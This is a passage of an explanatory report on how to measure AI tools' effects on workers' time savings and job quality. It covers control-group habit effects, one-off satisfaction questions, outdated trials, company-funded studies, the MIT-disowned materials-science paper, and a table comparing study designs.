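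Habit can also affect the control group. Someone who has used AI every day for a year may be slower without it than before they started, because they are out of practice. A study that takes the tool away then measures the benefit of AI plus the slowdown from suddenly losing it, so the saving looks larger than it would for a new user. UCLA and Wisconsin avoided this by giving AI scribes to doctors who were still writing their own notes, but people who work without AI are getting harder to find.

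Researchers can reduce these errors by following people for at least several months and reporting results for each period separately. In their final revision, Dillon and colleagues used only the second half of Microsoft's trial to estimate how much time users saved on email.

### One question about job quality

Some evaluations measure job quality only once, after workers get the tool. A worker who rates her satisfaction at 5 out of 7 may have rated it 4 or 6 before. Asking her to recall her earlier satisfaction does not help much, because someone who likes the tool may remember the old way of working as worse than it was.

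A single question also hides changes that cancel out, such as more variety but less control over the work. A question asked right after a task can miss the strain that people described to Ranganathan and Ye when they looked back.

The best remedy is to give everyone, including the control group, the same standard questionnaire before the change and several times afterwards, as researchers in Wisconsin did for exhaustion. Another is to study workers' choices instead of their opinions. METR asked people how much they would give up to keep AI tools at work for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29 per cent of their salary for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay, and suggests actually removing some people's access based on their answers. Such a study would show how much workers value the tool, but not whether they value it because it makes work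 pleasant or because their employer now expects them to work at its pace.

### Results for tools people no longer use

Trials take months to run and often a year or more to publish. The last revision of the paper on Microsoft's trial appeared about a year after the trial ended, and the analysis of Alibaba's agent took even longer. METR observes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. When surveys show larger savings than experiments, some of the difference may therefore come from improvements in AI rather than exaggeration.

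The published trials mainly tested assistants that draft or summarise, whereas agents can now complete some programming projects that would take a person days or weeks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The older trials therefore probably understate how much time current tools can save on tasks that suit them. They are also a poor guide to whether current tools improve or worsen job quality, because supervising several agents is a different job from editing a draft.

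Repeating the same study each year would help even more than publishing results faster. METR's two trials were less than a year apart and gave opposite results for the returning developers, even though the second probably understated the gain. Trials with a control group will become more expensive as doing tasks by hand takes longer relative to doing them with AI.

### Who runs and pays for the study

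The Figma trial also shows how a company's interest can affect the design of an honest study. All four researchers worked for Figma. They compared their tool with manual editing, allowed no one to use a competitor's AI, and chose tasks with a clear target image to copy. They sensibly had an outside firm recruit the participants and time the tasks, and they reported that professional designers, the group Figma is best known for serving, had no statistically significant time saving overall. Product managers accounted for most of the gain.

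The main risk, as in Microsoft's trial, is that a company will choose measures that flatter its product. It may also never publish a disappointing trial, so errors in published results tend to favour the product. Both are harder to do when the company registers its plan in advance, reports every outcome listed in it, and gives outsiders the data.

#### The materials-science paper that MIT disowned

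A study can be unsound even when it is independent of the company selling the tool. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper from late 2024, seemed to avoid most of the problems above. In it, Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described 1,018 scientists at a large American company. The company had given randomly chosen teams, in three waves, an AI tool that suggested new materials to test. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, but 82 per cent of them were less satisfied with their work because AI had taken over the creative part.

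One study appeared to be a large randomised trial that measured both real output and job quality. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had praised it.

Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Wall Street Journal*) that a computer scientist, Charles Elkan, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025 to question the study. He thought the AI tool was too good for the time it was supposedly in use, and wondered why a company with such valuable software would keep quiet about it. They took the matter to MIT. That May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

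MIT did not publish the details of its review. Dugan and Lahart report that the student told classmates he had real data and had faked only the agreement to use it. But Corning and 3M, the two companies Elkan thought might fit the description, said they had not run the experiment or shared data with the student. An early draft described 421 teams of scientists, and a version five months later described 221.

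The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post by a writer with a background in materials science, lists warning signs in the paper. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, whereas real trials on such complicated work usually produce some unclear results. It also seemed odd that a company would run a huge experiment on its own staff and then give the data to a student.

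Nobody should now cite the 44 per cent or 82 per cent figures, including as evidence that AI makes creative jobs less satisfying. The study's design was excellent on paper, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to ask whether the company and the data existed. Studies that rely on unnamed employers are therefore more trustworthy if an independent person has confirmed the source of the data.

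### What each design avoids

The table covers the errors that depend on a study's design. Studies of any design can also go out of date or reflect the interests of their funders.

| Design | Problems it avoids | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Short experiment with set tasks and a clock | Misjudged speed; tasks nobody would have done; unrecorded output | Effects on colleagues; novelty; tasks that suit AI unusually well |
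| Trial that randomises individual workers and uses software logs | Misjudged speed; differences between people with and without the tool | Effects on colleagues; work that logs cannot count; volunteers |
| Trial that randomises whole teams | The same, plus effects on colleagues in the same team | High cost; novelty if the trial is short |
| Trial that gives everyone AI but different versions | Refusal to work without AI | No estimate of the saving compared with no AI |
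| Staggered rollout with company records | Misjudged speed; lasting differences between workers or companies | Other changes that arrive with the tool |
| Survey linked to payroll records | Misremembered pay and paid hours | People choose whether to use AI; output and unpaid work go unrecorded |
| Diary that subtracts unused and unneeded work | Tasks nobody would have done | Misjudged speed; keen diary keepers |
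| Survey of minutes saved, without a control group | Few, though it is cheap and can include people whom trials miss | Misjudged speed; who answers; unrecorded output |
| Observation and interviews over several months | Novelty; job quality measured only once; unnoticed effects on colleagues | No comparison group; a small number of workplaces |
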